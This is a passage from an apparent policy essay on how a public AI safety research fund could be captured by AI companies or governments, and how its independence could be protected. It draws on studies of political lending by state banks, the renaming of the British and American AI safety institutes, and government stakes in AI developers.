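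Companies also have good reasons to want honest results. A developer that wrongly believes its agent is safe may face lawsuits and lose customers when the agent fails. For example, a hidden fault with a 10 percent chance of causing £200 million of losses has an expected loss of £20 million, so a £1 million test that reliably finds it is worth buying. Developers have also sometimes published bad news about their own systems. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by AI agents.

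But the developer in this example gets the full £20 million benefit by learning about the fault privately and fixing it. Publishing the result would help its rivals avoid the same mistake and might lead regulators to delay its product. The developer therefore has more reason to want an honest test than to want the results published, even though a public fund exists largely to pay for knowledge that others can use.

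## How governments can capture a public fund

A fund that is independent of AI companies still depends on the government that pays for it. Ministers may want its money to go to places and firms that help them politically. They may also stop it from publishing awkward results, or protect the value of the state's shares in the companies the fund studies.

### Lending by state banks

Economists have studied political favours most closely in state banks, because loan records show who borrowed, at what interest rate and whether they repaid. In *Government Ownership of Banks* (2002), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared two explanations for why governments own banks. The "development" view is that governments want to finance useful projects that private lenders neglect, and the "political" view is that they want to reward their supporters.

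The three economists calculated the state's share of the assets of the ten largest banks in each of 92 countries. The average was about 59 percent in 1970 and 42 percent in 1995. Credit and income later grew more slowly in countries where the state's share was larger in 1970. An extra ten percentage points of state ownership was associated with roughly 0.2 percentage points less economic growth a year.

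The economists took this as support for the political view, but a comparison between countries can't show that state banks caused the slow growth. State banks were most common in poor countries with inefficient governments and weak property rights, conditions that could slow growth by themselves. Studies of borrowers within one country avoid much of this problem.

*The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Paola Sapienza, 2004) compared Italian companies that had the same credit score but borrowed from different banks. State banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks, and the discount was larger in areas where the political party linked to the bank was stronger. State banks were also especially generous to firms in depressed regions, so part of the discount could reflect a legitimate subsidy, but a policy of helping poor regions doesn't explain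 why the discount was larger where the party was stronger.

The favours were more expensive in Pakistan. For *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (2005), Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian matched the directors of more than 90,000 firms with lists of election candidates. Firms with a politician on the board borrowed 45 percent more than others and had a 50 percent higher default rate. If a bank lent an ordinary firm $100,000 and expected to lose 10 percent, or $10,000, it would lend a connected firm $145,000 and expect to lose 15 percent, or nearly $22,000.

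Only government banks gave connected firms this treatment. Private banks lent to the same kinds of firms in the same economy, so the politicians' companies probably weren't just better customers. The advantage also grew when the politician's party was in power. Khwaja and Mian estimated the cost to Pakistan at 0.3 to 1.9 percent of GDP a year.

Daniel Carvalho's *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks* (2014) examined whether political lending also changes what companies do, using data on Brazilian manufacturers, some of which were eligible for loans from government banks. Before close elections, eligible firms borrowed more from these banks and hired more people in regions that mattered to the politicians in power. The same firms later added fewer jobs elsewhere. The loans therefore seem to have moved jobs to politically important regions, so counting only the new jobs there would have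 exaggerated the benefit.

### More favourable findings on state banks

State banks look better in some later research. *A Reappraisal of State-Owned Banks* (2007), by Eduardo Levy Yeyati, Alejandro Micco and Ugo Panizza, found a weaker link between state ownership and slow growth than earlier work had suggested. State banks were less profitable than similar private banks in developing countries, but not in industrial ones. State banks may also have helped steady the economy, because they cut lending less in recessions.

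A government-owned bank can do some good even when its lending is political. In *Bank ownership, lending, and local economic performance* (2015), Nicholas Coleman and Leo Feler studied Brazil during the 2008 financial crisis. Places with many government-bank branches received more credit and kept more jobs than other places. But politics influenced where the loans went, which slowed productivity growth.

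China's experience is also mixed. In *Government Credit, a Double-Edged Sword* (2018), Hong Ru found that when the China Development Bank lent to a state-owned company, private firms in the same industry shrank, while private firms that bought from that industry grew. The bank's infrastructure loans also helped private firms. Its lending to a city depended partly on when the city's leaders had taken office, because new leaders wanted to build a record that would help them get promoted.

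The Brazilian crisis loans may be a case of what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, because political favours reduced the loans' value but may not have eliminated it.

### From loans to research grants

The lending studies are a poor guide to how much political favouritism to expect in research grants. A bank can lend to thousands of firms across a country, and a loan to a factory can create jobs before the next election. The Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 might employ a few researchers for two years, which would win very few votes. A large computing centre is more politically useful, because a minister can announce construction jobs and be photographed opening it.

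Favouritism is also harder to detect in grants than in loans. Sapienza could compare interest rates, and Khwaja and Mian could count defaults, but grants have neither. A weak alignment project may look much like a good project that failed.

Some direct evidence comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on scientific reviewers to rank grant applications, and Congress by custom doesn't assign the agency's research money to particular projects. Deepak Hegde found in *Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review* (2009) that states with a member on the House subcommittee that sets the NIH's budget received about 6 to 10 percent more research money than states without one. For a state that would otherwise receive $500 million, that is an extra $30 million to $50 million.

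Politicians can get this result without contacting reviewers, for instance by asking the agency to spend more on diseases that their local universities study. A safety fund could face the same pressure. A legislator whose district has a robotics laboratory might press for a programme on robot safety, and reviewers would then honestly choose the best robotics proposals. An auditor who looked only at the reviewers' scores would find nothing wrong, so the auditor would also need to compare the fund's list of topics with what its scientific advisers had recommended.

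### The renaming of the British and American institutes

Ministers can also change what a public body works on. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, but they changed the institutes' work in quite different ways.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens and support economic growth, and said the institute's work would otherwise continue.

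Later events mostly support what he said. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds some of the most theoretical safety research that any government supports. The decision did remove bias research from the institute's agenda, and people who consider discrimination a serious harm have reason to object. But it was ordinary policy, because the minister announced it in public and explained it.

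The American institute moved further from its original purpose. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 within NIST, the national standards agency, to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Lutnick said others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

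CAISI's new tasks included promoting American competitiveness, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and guarding against what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. It kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that the centre could test the models' capabilities.

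A researcher studying dangerous capabilities could have continued much the same work after the change of name. But if managers took the new mission seriously, researchers who studied the fairness of AI systems, or whose findings supported stricter rules on American companies, would have had to change their work. Lutnick announced that mission openly, but the administration was much less open about its later decisions on the centre.

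### The order to stop publishing

The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The government could have addressed reasonable concerns about him testing his former employer's models by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. His employment history was also already known when officials chose him.

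In May, officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its new testing agreements, according to a person who spoke to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House was then preparing an executive order on advanced AI, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. It also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. CAISI was already doing similar work, but the order gave it no role.

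Press accounts differ on what officials told the centre to stop. Semafor reported that officials told it to stop its efforts while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a narrower instruction to pause public reports while internal testing continued. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. Officials most likely stopped the centre's publications but not its tests.

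The government's stated aims were innovation and stronger defences against cyberattacks, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That risk is a good reason to keep some results secret, because a report on how a model broke into a water company's network could help someone repeat the attack.

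It is a weaker reason to stop every report. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the order's security aims in a letter but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The government could have removed dangerous details from such reports and released the rest.

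In November the centre had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's reason, that the old term no longer reflected what the technology could do.

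Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let the White House soften findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought that a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre's regular budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year government loan.

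The evidence that this was political capture is mixed. The administration used private instructions to change the centre's public output without openly changing its mission. But most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and none of it shows that the White House suppressed a particular finding to protect a company. OpenAI had even asked the government to strengthen the centre. Disagreement between departments could also explain much of what happened, because the June order gave the Treasury and the security agencies work that the Commerce Department had been doing.

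Losing the right to publish would be especially damaging for a public AI safety fund, because the public-good argument for funding research depends on everyone being able to use the results. Suppose a fund spends £10 million on a method for detecting sabotage by AI agents, and five developers would each use it. If the government classifies the method and shares it with only two of them, the other three remain exposed to sabotage even though taxpayers paid for all of the research. Some secrecy may still be necessary, but the fund should have to justify it for each result.

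### OpenAI's offer of shares

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to go easy on it. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March.

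OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well. The shares would go into a body like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman argued that this would give the public a share of the profits from AI. The offer would also have been useful to OpenAI, which a week earlier had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. There is no evidence that the offer changed how the government treated the model.

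Senior officials had already discussed what to do with such shares. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The administration had dropped an earlier plan for a sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of concern about the national debt. Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in giving up equity.

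Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the state to take far more. He proposed a national sovereign wealth fund on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and he has argued that the government should own 50 percent of the big AI companies because they built their systems from human knowledge without permission or payment.

Neither plan had produced a deal or a law by the start of December. When TIME asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with Anthropic had said in July that the company had held no talks about a government stake. By late November Trump was publicly considering a stake in NVIDIA instead, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described OpenAI's offer as something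 reported in July. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Sanders's plan would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

The administration has made many similar investments. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says Congress didn't approve the investments. The largest, a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, cost $8.9 billion. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, those shares were worth as much as $61 billion in 2026, then fell to roughly $41 billion within weeks.

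### What a safety rule would cost a state that owns shares

Suppose the government owns 5 percent of OpenAI and considers a rule that would delay new models until they pass stricter tests. Investors expect lower profits, and the company's value falls by 10 percent. The loss to the state is

loss to the state = share owned × company's value × fall in value

which is 0.05 × $852 billion × 0.10, or about $4.3 billion. That would fund the American testing centre at its regular budget for 426 years. The table gives the loss for both proposed stakes, and for the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in the autumn.

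| State's share | Value of OpenAI | Value of the state's shares | Loss if the company's value falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 5% | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $7 billion |
| 50% | $852 billion | $426 billion | $42.6 billion |
| 50% | $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $70 billion |

A government that cared only about its citizens' welfare would compare the whole cost of the rule with the harm it prevents. If the rule cost all shareholders $85 billion and prevented an expected $200 billion of damage, it would be worth having, whoever owned the shares. The danger is that the official who manages the shares sees the loss almost immediately, while nobody sees the accidents the rule prevents.

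Governments already have a financial interest in companies' profits because they tax them. The US federal government taxes company profits at 21 percent, so it would receive $21 of every $100 of OpenAI's taxable profit. A 5 percent stake would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79. That would increase the existing conflict of interest by about a fifth, whereas a 50 percent stake would nearly triple it.

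Shares can still influence ministers more than taxes do, because their price changes every day and the government can credit the public with any gains. If the $42.6 billion were divided equally among about 340 million Americans, each would own $125 of OpenAI and lose $12.50 from the rule. Few people would protest over that, but if the government held 50 percent stakes in several companies, each person could have thousands of dollars at risk, and a candidate could promise to protect the dividend by relaxing safety rules.

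A stake in one developer would also give the state a reason to favour it over its rivals. If a licensing decision moved $50 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, a government with 5 percent of OpenAI alone would gain $2.5 billion. Altman's plan for every leading company to contribute would remove this reason to favour one, but the government would still have a financial interest in protecting all of them from new competitors and costly rules.

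The best evidence that ownership weakens enforcement comes from environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private organisations covered by American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. But they belonged entirely to governments, and many were local utilities that couldn't simply close, so a 5 percent stake in a rich technology company may weaken enforcement much less.

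The state could use income from its shares to pay for safety research. Selling 1 percent of a $42.6 billion holding each year would raise $426 million, far more than the American centre receives. The state would probably have to sell shares rather than rely on dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he didn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time. But if the research budget came from share sales, a 10 percent fall in the share price would cut it by about $43 million. A safety fund would therefore lose income if it discovered a serious fault in OpenAI's models and the share price fell as a result.

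### Voting for caution

Supporters of public ownership can reply that a shareholder has a say in how a company behaves. A state has a better reason than most investors to want caution, because it would have to deal with a disaster. Suppose a six-month delay would lower OpenAI's value by $8.5 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. A private investor with a 5 percent stake would lose about $430 million and vote against the delay. A state with the same stake would lose as much on its shares but spare the public an expected $10 billion of damage, so it should vote in favour.

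This argument about motives is sensible, but the state's vote might be useless. A 5 percent shareholder can't win a vote alone, and the American government got no seat on Intel's board with its 9.9 percent stake. At Anthropic, the founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even a government that bought every share on public sale couldn't outvote them. A trust whose five members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors.

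Smaller shareholders can still persuade companies to change their behaviour. Norway's oil fund, for example, has done so through years of talks, but an AI developer could release several new generations of models in that time.

A government can also obtain control without a share of the profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the American government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as plant closures. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* notes that this share gave the government no equity. A golden share in an AI developer could let the state block the release of a model that failed independent safety tests without losing money by doing so. Ministers could also abuse the veto, for instance to punish a company that had criticised them.

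### Bostrom's case for open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader argument for letting governments own shares in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under his model, private companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people, firms and governments anywhere could invest in them. Each company's home country would regulate it, probably much more strictly than ordinary businesses.

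Bostrom compares this model with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. One government would control a national project, and other countries might fear that it would use the technology against them. If their citizens and pension funds owned part of the company instead, those countries would share in the gains and have less reason to sabotage it or race to build their own. Countries already have company law and stock markets, so they could adopt this model faster than they could negotiate a treaty.

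He also sees a safety benefit in having two centres of power. A dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a government that ran the project itself would need nobody else's. This is a good argument against full nationalisation, but it weakens as the host government's stake grows, because the regulator then shares the financial interest of the company it is supposed to restrain.

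Open investment is only partly fair because people buy shares in proportion to their wealth. A country that can invest $50 billion would get 50 times the benefit of one that can invest $1 billion. Early investors would also keep very large gains, though Bostrom replies that his model allows governments to tax them.

How a government buys shares also affects safety. If it buys $1 billion of new shares, the company can spend the money on computing power and may build dangerous systems sooner. If it buys existing shares on the stock market, the money goes to the sellers, although strong demand can make it easier for the company to raise more money later. A government that wanted influence without speeding up development would therefore buy existing shares, but these usually carry only one ordinary vote each.

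Bostrom's model mainly addresses conflict between countries and the distribution of benefits. It doesn't depend on shareholders voting for caution, and it leaves safety largely to the host government's rules. It also offers little help with research that no company will pay for.

### Sovereign funds' stakes in Anthropic

Foreign governments' investment funds already own part of Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused developer. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the company's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for business and coding.

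Singapore's sovereign fund GIC also invested in that round. In February 2026, it led a $30 billion round with the American investment firm Coatue that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. GIC (2026) gave commercial reasons, describing Anthropic as a market leader in AI for businesses. GIC helped lead another round in May, and GIC (2026) named Temasek and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the other significant investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's value had risen to $965 billion.

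These funds haven't said how much of Anthropic each owns. They did not describe the investments as grants for safety research, and the announcements reserve no money for it. Suppose a sovereign fund buys $1 billion of new shares and the company spends 5 percent of its money on safety work. At most $50 million of the investment goes to safety, and the rest pays for everything else, including more capable models. If another investor would have bought the same shares, the sovereign fund has added no money to safety or to the company's other work.

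That second possibility is likely, because Anthropic has had plenty of investors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion from its November 2026 public offering alone. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A government that wanted to pay for safety research would get far more of it from a $50 million grant than from $1 billion of Anthropic shares, though it would give up any profit.

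Singapore has the same kind of conflict of interest that the United States would have if it owned a stake in OpenAI. Its government supports an AI safety institute, while its investment funds gain when Anthropic's value rises. Singapore has much less power over Anthropic than the United States does, so the conflict is smaller, but the institute should still disclose the investment when it reports on Anthropic's models.

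Anthropic's voting structure limits what any of these governments can demand, but investors can have influence without votes. In July 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a message that the company would seek money from Gulf states. He acknowledged that taking the money could enrich authoritarian rulers, and that a company hoping for their next investment might find it harder to refuse them.

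## Protecting the fund's independence

Companies and ministers can both distort a safety fund's decisions, so its founders need to write protections into its rules before it has money to give away. Four bodies have between them tried most of these protections. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. The UK Green Investment Bank financed renewable energy until the government sold it. Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation outlasted a government that wanted to abolish it. Britain's research agency ARIA chooses its own programmes with very little control from ministers.

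### Legal form

A unit inside a ministry is the cheapest form for the fund, but a minister can order it to change its work, as happened to the American AI safety institute. A separate legal body makes this kind of political capture harder, but it needs its own lawyers, accountants and managers, which a fund with ten staff may struggle to afford.

Britain launched the Green Investment Bank in October 2012 as a company, with the business department as sole shareholder. Parliament wrote five green purposes into law, including lower greenhouse gas emissions and the protection of biodiversity. According to the National Audit Office's *The Green Investment Bank* (2017), the company form kept ministers out of investment decisions and freed the bank from some public-sector pay rules. By March 2017 the bank had committed £3.4 billion to 100 projects, and private investors had added £8.6 billion.

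But a government can sell a company. In June 2015 ministers announced plans to privatise the bank, partly to take it off the public accounts and reduce recorded debt. The national statistics office advised that the bank would count as public as long as the law protected its green purposes, so Parliament agreed to repeal that protection.

The government replaced it with a special share. A new non-profit company would hold the share, and its five independent trustees could veto any change to the bank's green purposes. In its *Progress update on implementing the GIB special share*, the Green Investment Bank promised that it would remain "permanently under a legally enforceable obligation" to invest only in line with those purposes.

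Macquarie, an Australian financial group, bought the Green Investment Bank for £1.6 billion in August 2017. The trustees had no say over the bank's investments or strategy, and they relied on Macquarie for their funding. Macquarie said it would invest or arrange £3 billion over three years. A committee of UK MPs pointed out in *The sale of the Green Investment Bank* that the sale agreement listed such commitments only as intentions, so they had no legal force.

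Macquarie kept that promise and never asked to change the green purposes, but it moved new investment to other parts of its group. The Green Purposes Company's *Annual Letter 2024* (2024) reported that the bank now made few or no new investments and that the trustees would retire the special share during 2025. The trustees considered the arrangement a success because Macquarie had written the purposes into the rules of some of its funds. Even so, an obligation meant to be permanent was due to end after about eight years, though no one had broken it.

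The owner of a safety fund could do the same by leaving its mandate unchanged and putting all new money into a sister company that builds commercial AI. A special share should therefore also let its holders veto the transfer of the fund's staff, money or name. The holders need an income the owner can't cut off.

### Appointing and removing the board

Whoever appoints the board can choose members who will do what the appointer wants without being told. At the Health Effects Institute, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board's members, so neither side can fill the board with its own supporters. According to the institute, the board then appoints the scientific committees without consulting either sponsor. However, joint approval also lets each side block candidates who have criticised it, which favours people who have criticised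 neither.

Rules on appointments can still slow down a government acting alone. Suppose a board has nine members with nine-year terms, and one term ends each year. A government that lasts four years will appoint four members, one short of a majority. It could get round this by dismissing members, so the law should allow dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. It could also leave seats empty, just as the American testing centre has been left without a permanent director, so members should stay until their successors take office. These rules also make it harder to remove a poor chair.

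A fund's owner can override even a good board. Before the Green Investment Bank was sold, its directors worried that restructuring it for a buyer might conflict with their legal duties. The business department, as shareholder, passed a special resolution, and the directors went ahead with the restructuring.

### Limits on ministerial direction

Elected politicians answer for a public fund's money, so they should have some say over how the fund uses it. Australia let ministers set general rules for the Clean Energy Finance Corporation and left individual investments to its board. The *Clean Energy Finance Corporation Bill 2012* (Parliament of Australia, 2012) required ministers to issue an investment mandate and consult the board about it, and limited what the mandate could contain.

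This stops a minister from demanding a loan for a friend's company, but general rules can have much the same effect as a specific order. Rogers explains in *CEFC mandate shift planned* that ministers could set rules on risk, eligible investments and the balance between technologies. After the Senate refused to abolish the corporation, the government considered using these powers to favour household solar water heaters over wind farms. In 2015 it proposed banning the corporation from financing wind farms and rooftop solar panels, but a new prime minister's government later dropped the ban.

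A minister who disliked research on American AI models could similarly tell a safety fund to concentrate on those from other countries. The law should require ministers to publish each direction with the board's reply, and should forbid directions that exclude work the mandate covers.

ARIA has more freedom. The UK government promised it "maximum autonomy" over its research and choice of projects. An official told Research Professional News, in *Officials are "trying to protect" new agency from themselves*, that ministers had "signed in blood" to protect its independence. But under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ministers can give the agency binding directions for national security reasons.

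That exception would matter more for an AI safety fund than for most science, because almost any study of dangerous capabilities could affect national security. The Act also allows ministers to attach conditions to the agency's grants. Some of the promised independence rests on weaker documents, such as DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how the agency and the science department work together but conveys no legal powers.

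### Length of funding

A minister who can't direct a fund may still be able to cut off its money. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation survived largely because the 2012 Act that created it also set up a special account for its A$10 billion, so a new government needed another law to take the money away.

Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the election in 2013 and tried to pass that law. The Senate, where the coalition lacked a majority, rejected the abolition bill for a second time in June 2014. The Guardian's *Double dissolution trigger provided by Senate rejection of bill to abolish CEFC* (2014) noted that this gave Abbott the right to call an early election for both houses of parliament. He didn't call one. Later in 2014, the government agreed not to bring the bill back that year, as part of its efforts to pass another climate law, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Clean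 Energy Finance Corporation Act 2012*.

The threat alone did some damage. The bill was still before the Senate when Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott in 2015. SBS's *Confusion about clean energy agency* quotes the corporation's chair, Jillian Broadbent, as saying that some people in the industry thought it was about to close. Kavanagh reports in *CEFC's role expands* that parliament later widened the corporation's purpose and allocated another A$20.5 billion.

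The Australian law worked because the government didn't control the Senate. A British government with a large majority can usually repeal a law it dislikes. The Green Investment Bank had even less protection, because the Treasury had agreed to fund it only until 2015 and didn't let it borrow. When that money ran short, selling the bank seemed to be the solution. ARIA's protection is somewhere in between. The UK Parliament barred ministers from dissolving the agency by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, but the agency could still exist in law with almost no money.

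A safety fund could instead receive five years of funding at the start and another year's funding each year after that. If a new government stopped paying, the fund could still honour its existing grants and operate for several years. But the public would also have to put up with a bad fund for that long, so the founders should schedule an independent review in the third year that can recommend closing it.

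### Caps on contributions

A cap on each contributor stops any one company from becoming so important that managers are afraid to lose it. If a company may provide at most a share c of the fund's total, then

largest contribution = c / (1 − c) × money from everyone else

If each company's contribution were capped at 5 percent of the fund's total, a company could give £1 million when other sources gave £19 million. The same cap would have cut OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, which several AI companies back, from £5.6 million to about £1.1 million. The lost £4.5 million or so would have funded ten projects of average size.

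Companies could evade a cap by giving through a subsidiary or a friendly foundation, or by giving computing credits, which may not appear in the total. The fund should count related donors as one and value credits at what it would have paid for the same service. It also needs a cap on companies' combined share, because five developers with the same interest could otherwise provide 25 percent between them.

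### Pooling company money

The Health Effects Institute relies more on pooling than on a low cap. It has received half of its core funds from the EPA and the rest from the vehicle industry, according to the EPA. The agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) put its grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million, so the industry's half should have been about the same. Twenty-four manufacturers were contributing when GAO reviewed the institute in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). If they had shared the industry's half equally, each would have provided about 2 percent of the core budget.

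Because the money goes into a common budget, a carmaker can't choose a flattering project to pay for. Some companies will give less because they can't advertise their own project. Companies can also still choose research by paying for special studies outside the pool. The institute accepts separate money for some work, so this risk is real, although outside funding doesn't show that a sponsor influenced the results.

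The equal split also works because the two sponsors want different things. A carmaker benefits from evidence that exhaust is harmless, while the EPA has to defend its pollution limits in court. But an AI ministry may want domestic AI companies to grow as much as the companies themselves want to. If both sponsors prefer reassuring results, they will not balance each other, so a safety fund should keep companies' combined share well below half.

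### Conflict-of-interest rules and separate review

People who choose a project have a reason to see it succeed. The Health Effects Institute therefore has one committee to select research and another to review the finished work. The institute's best-known test involved a study it had not funded.

Researchers at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this Six Cities study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

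Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, which checked a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28 percent, very close to the original. It also found a greater risk among people with less education, which the first analysis had not shown. A separate group of reviewers assessed the team's work before the institute published it.

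The reanalysis made it much harder to argue that the Harvard researchers had made a mistake, but in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives still subpoenaed the EPA for the data. The same method could help with AI. If a developer disputed a finding that its agents had hidden sabotage, an outside team could examine the confidential records without publishing them.

Separate review takes time and draws on a small pool of experts, which strict rules on personal conflicts shrink further. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which examined grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health, found that reviewers were more biased about work in their own area but also better at judging it. Their knowledge improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them. A ban on everyone with a link to an applicant could therefore produce worse decisions. A better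 rule would exclude people with a direct financial interest and let close colleagues advise without voting.

Disclosing outside interests takes little effort, but the disclosures can easily be made useless. Democracy for Sale, a British investigative newsletter, reported that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had nearly 500 outside interests in technology. The public can learn little from a list that long unless the agency also records which decisions he stayed out of. To discourage officials from favouring a future employer, a safety fund could require senior staff to wait a year before joining a company whose applications they had handled, though some good candidates would turn down a job at the fund as a result.

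### Publication rights

The right to publish protects a fund from companies that want to hide a fault and ministers who want to avoid embarrassment. The Health Effects Institute publishes all its results, with a commentary from its review committee. A safety fund could put the same rule in every grant, but allow a delay of up to 60 days to fix a dangerous security flaw. Only an independent panel should be able to extend the delay. Some developers will refuse to share their models on these terms.

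The public also needs to know who received money and why. British ministers exempted ARIA, which has an £800 million budget, from the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that requests would burden a small agency that had to move quickly. Unlock Democracy pointed out in *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* that DARPA, the American agency on which ARIA was modelled, has to answer such requests. The Labour Party, then in opposition, accused ministers of "ducking oversight", according to openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*. In 2022 the information regulator ruled that the government could not withhold its evidence for the exemption (5 Essex Chambers, *Looking Behind the Curtain*, 2022).

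Democracy for Sale then used separate rules on public access to environmental information to ask ARIA who had received money under a programme on measuring the Earth's climate. The agency replied that this wasn't environmental information. After the regulator disagreed, the agency released details of about £5 million in grants to start-ups and universities. The regulator upheld part of the complaint, but not the part about a small amount of commercial information that the agency had withheld (ICO, 2025).

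The agency disclosed more in response to a later request about its research on cooling the climate. It provided copies of the project proposals, and ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) concluded that it probably held nothing further. But the environmental rules would seldom help someone asking about alignment grants. A safety fund should be subject to ordinary information law, with exceptions for dangerous technical details. It can keep the burden small by publishing the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant before anyone asks.

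### Computing capacity

A fund that can run experiments on its own machines has less reason to please companies that give away computing credits. Renting 500 AI chips all year at £2 per chip hour would cost about £8.8 million, nearly half the budget of a £20 million fund. A small fund would therefore do better with guaranteed hours on a public supercomputer.

A ministry that runs the supercomputer the fund uses could give priority to start-ups it wants to promote, and a chip supplier could offer hardware on condition that researchers use its software. The fund's computing contract should therefore guarantee it a specific number of hours and let it choose the experiments.

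### Audit

Financial auditors check whether a fund's accounts match its spending. A safety fund also needs auditors who can check its awards for signs of political or industry capture. These audits take up staff time and can make managers avoid risky projects, because failures look bad in an audit report.

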